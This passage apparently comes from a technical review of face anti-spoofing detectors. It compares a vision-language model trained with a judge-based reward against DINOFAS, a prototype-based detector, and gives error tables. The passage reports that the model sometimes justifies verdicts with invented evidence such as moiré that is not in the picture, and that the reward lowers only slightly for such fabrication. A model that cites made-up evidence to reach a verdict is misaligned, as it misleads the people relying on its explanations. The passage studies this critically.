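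The quick verdicts had a mean HTER of 10.54%, three percentage points higher than the final ones. This is some evidence that the tools contribute, though training also rewarded a correct final verdict five times as much as a correct quick one. A version that could only enlarge the picture had an HTER of 10.63%. Researchers could test whether the verdict depends on a tool's output by giving the model the output from a different picture and seeing whether the verdict changes.

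### A judge for the reasoning

Yu and Yu (2026) point out in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* that a detector can reach a correct verdict through invented evidence, and that rewarding correct verdicts alone will reinforce this. They try to reward the content of the reasoning, and call an explanation grounded if the evidence it describes is in the picture.

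They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 14,286 pictures from CelebA-Spoof with written explanations. They then used reinforcement learning, with a larger vision-language model as the judge. The judge gives each explanation 1 to 5 points for evidence (D₁), logic (D₂) and correct use of anti-spoofing knowledge (D₃). Its reward is

r_judge = 0.5(D₁ − 1)/4 + 0.25(D₂ − 1)/4 + 0.25(D₃ − 1)/4

The total reward is 0.1 for the format, 0.5 for a correct verdict and 0.4 × r_judge. A model that correctly calls a picture a spoof earns 1.0 with full marks from the judge. If it invents the moiré but argues well, with D₁ at 1 and the other two scores at 5, it still earns 0.8. The honest explanation therefore earns more, but an invented cue lowers the reward by only 0.2, while a wrong verdict lowers it by 0.5.

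The table gives ACERs in per cent. LCC-FASD is a crowd-collected dataset. The last row is the average of three training runs.

| Model | CelebA-Spoof | LCC-FASD | MSU-MFSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 13.4 | 32.2 | 48.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 9.8 | 28.2 | 41.0 |
| Language model, written explanations only | 3.3 | 28.8 | 43.1 |
| With rewards for format and verdict | 3.3 | 27.0 | 42.9 |
| With the judge as well | 3.4 | 27.7 | 41.3 |

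The evidence is weak for Yu and Yu's claim that the judge is responsible for the gains. On LCC-FASD, the version without the judge did slightly better. On MSU-MFSD, the judge lowered the error by 1.6 points on average, but one of the three runs with it had an error of 42.7%, almost the same as the single run without it. CLIP, which gives no reasons, did about as well on both new datasets.

An error of 41% on MSU-MFSD is also surprisingly high, given that TAR-FAS, which was also trained on CelebA-Spoof, had an HTER of 5.71% on the same dataset. The two teams used different amounts of training data and different face crops, and TAR-FAS applies a threshold to a score instead of reading the verdict from the text. ResNet-50 was near chance in Yu and Yu's test too, so their data preparation may explain part of the error.

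### When a verdict names moiré

Of these three training signals, only the judge checks the picture for moiré when an explanation mentions it. Yu and Yu give the judge the true label because a judge that misclassified pictures would give misleading rewards. But a judge given the label "replay" may readily accept a claim of moiré, because replays are expected to show it. Yu and Yu don't compare the judge's scores with those of human experts.

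They also don't report how often the explanations were grounded before and after training. They describe 94 live faces that the model wrongly rejected before training with the judge, citing signs of recapture, printing or gloss that weren't there, and correctly accepted afterwards. These cases show that the model sometimes cites false evidence, but they don't give a failure rate because they were chosen for having improved. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor *From Intuition to Investigation* gives a rate, so it remains unknown how often these detectors name a cue that isn't there.

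Even the improved explanations can be poor evidence of a live face. In one of Yu and Yu's examples, the model accepts a man's face because the lighting is good, the features are visible and the glasses don't hide his eyes, all of which could be true of a good print.

A grounded explanation may also have little to do with the decision. Suppose a detector mentions moiré in 100 replays and people can see it in 80 of them, so 80% of the explanations are grounded. If researchers remove the moiré from those 80 pictures and the verdict changes in only 20, most of the verdicts didn't depend on it. The detector might have relied on blur and mentioned moiré because explanations of replays usually do. A judge that compares the text with the picture can measure only whether the explanation is grounded. To test whether the verdict depended on the cue, researchers have to change the cue, as they do when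 testing a heatmap.

### Centring the features on live faces

Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *DINOFAS*, return to a detector that gives only a score. They start from DINOv3 with LoRA and, like George and Marcel in the method described earlier, train on spoofs but require only live faces to form a compact group. The network learns a prototype c, a point that represents live faces, and scores a picture with features z by its distance from that point:

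d = ‖ z/‖z‖ − c/‖c‖ ‖

Because the vectors are divided by their lengths, d depends only on their directions and lies between 0 and 2. Training pushes live faces below 0.5, or within about 29° of the prototype, and spoofs above 1.6, or more than about 106° away.

A second branch learns to identify the attack type, but its classification loss doesn't update the shared encoder. Another loss term discourages the two branches from using the same features. The method also mixes the styles of images that share a label, much as Fang and Damer do.

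Ibrahim and colleagues used the leave-one-dataset-out test on MCIO, so their results can't be compared with those of Lorenz and colleagues, who trained on one dataset at a time. The number of training datasets greatly affects the error. FLIP's best version had a mean error of 22.9% in the single-dataset tests, while FLIP has an error of 3.01% when trained on several datasets. The next table gives HTERs in per cent for detectors tested on the same held-out datasets.

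| Detector | MSU-MFSD | CASIA-FASD | Replay-Attack | OULU-NPU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with LoRA, ordinary classifier | 13.33 | 11.85 | 8.87 | 9.34 | 10.85 |
| DINOFAS | 3.75 | 7.59 | 17.25 | 7.77 | 9.09 |
| FoundPAD (ViT-L) | 16.90 | 6.00 | 9.90 | 5.87 | 9.67 |
| FLIP | 4.95 | 0.54 | 4.25 | 2.31 | 3.01 |
| I-FAS | 0.32 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.74 | 1.33 |
| TAR-FAS | 2.86 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.91 | 1.30 |

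DINOFAS has the lowest mean among the methods in its paper's comparison, which leaves out FLIP and the two language-model detectors. Three methods in the earlier MCIO table, including frequency masking, also had lower means without a foundation model of this kind. TAR-FAS had some advantage because its tool-use examples come from CelebA-Spoof, which is not part of MCIO.

Compared with an ordinary classifier on the same encoder, DINOFAS lowers the mean HTER by 1.8 points, but its mean AUC is slightly lower (0.944 against 0.948) and its error on Replay-Attack is almost twice as high. Centring the features on live faces did not help by itself, since the version with the prototype and style blending but no attack branch had a mean HTER of 14.16%, worse than the ordinary classifier's.

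Adding the attack branch without the term that separates the branches lowered the error to 13.45%. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute this to isolating the attack labels. But in that version the branch has almost no way to affect the encoder or the score, so the 0.7-point drop may only be variation between runs.

DINOFAS did better when fewer conditions changed between training and testing. On Protocol III of OULU-NPU, where only the phone camera is new, its ACER was 0.17%. When Ibrahim and colleagues left one attack type at a time out of training on SiW-Mv2, its mean HTER was 4.31%, compared with 5.09% for an earlier DINO detector. The HTER was highest for the funny-eye attack (19.62%) and ordinary prints (9.88%), while paper masks caused no errors.

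DINOFAS had an HTER of 7.47% on obfuscation make-up. A detector that relied purely on signs of life would be near 50%, so DINOFAS must be using something else, perhaps traces of make-up it learned from the two other make-up attacks in its training data.
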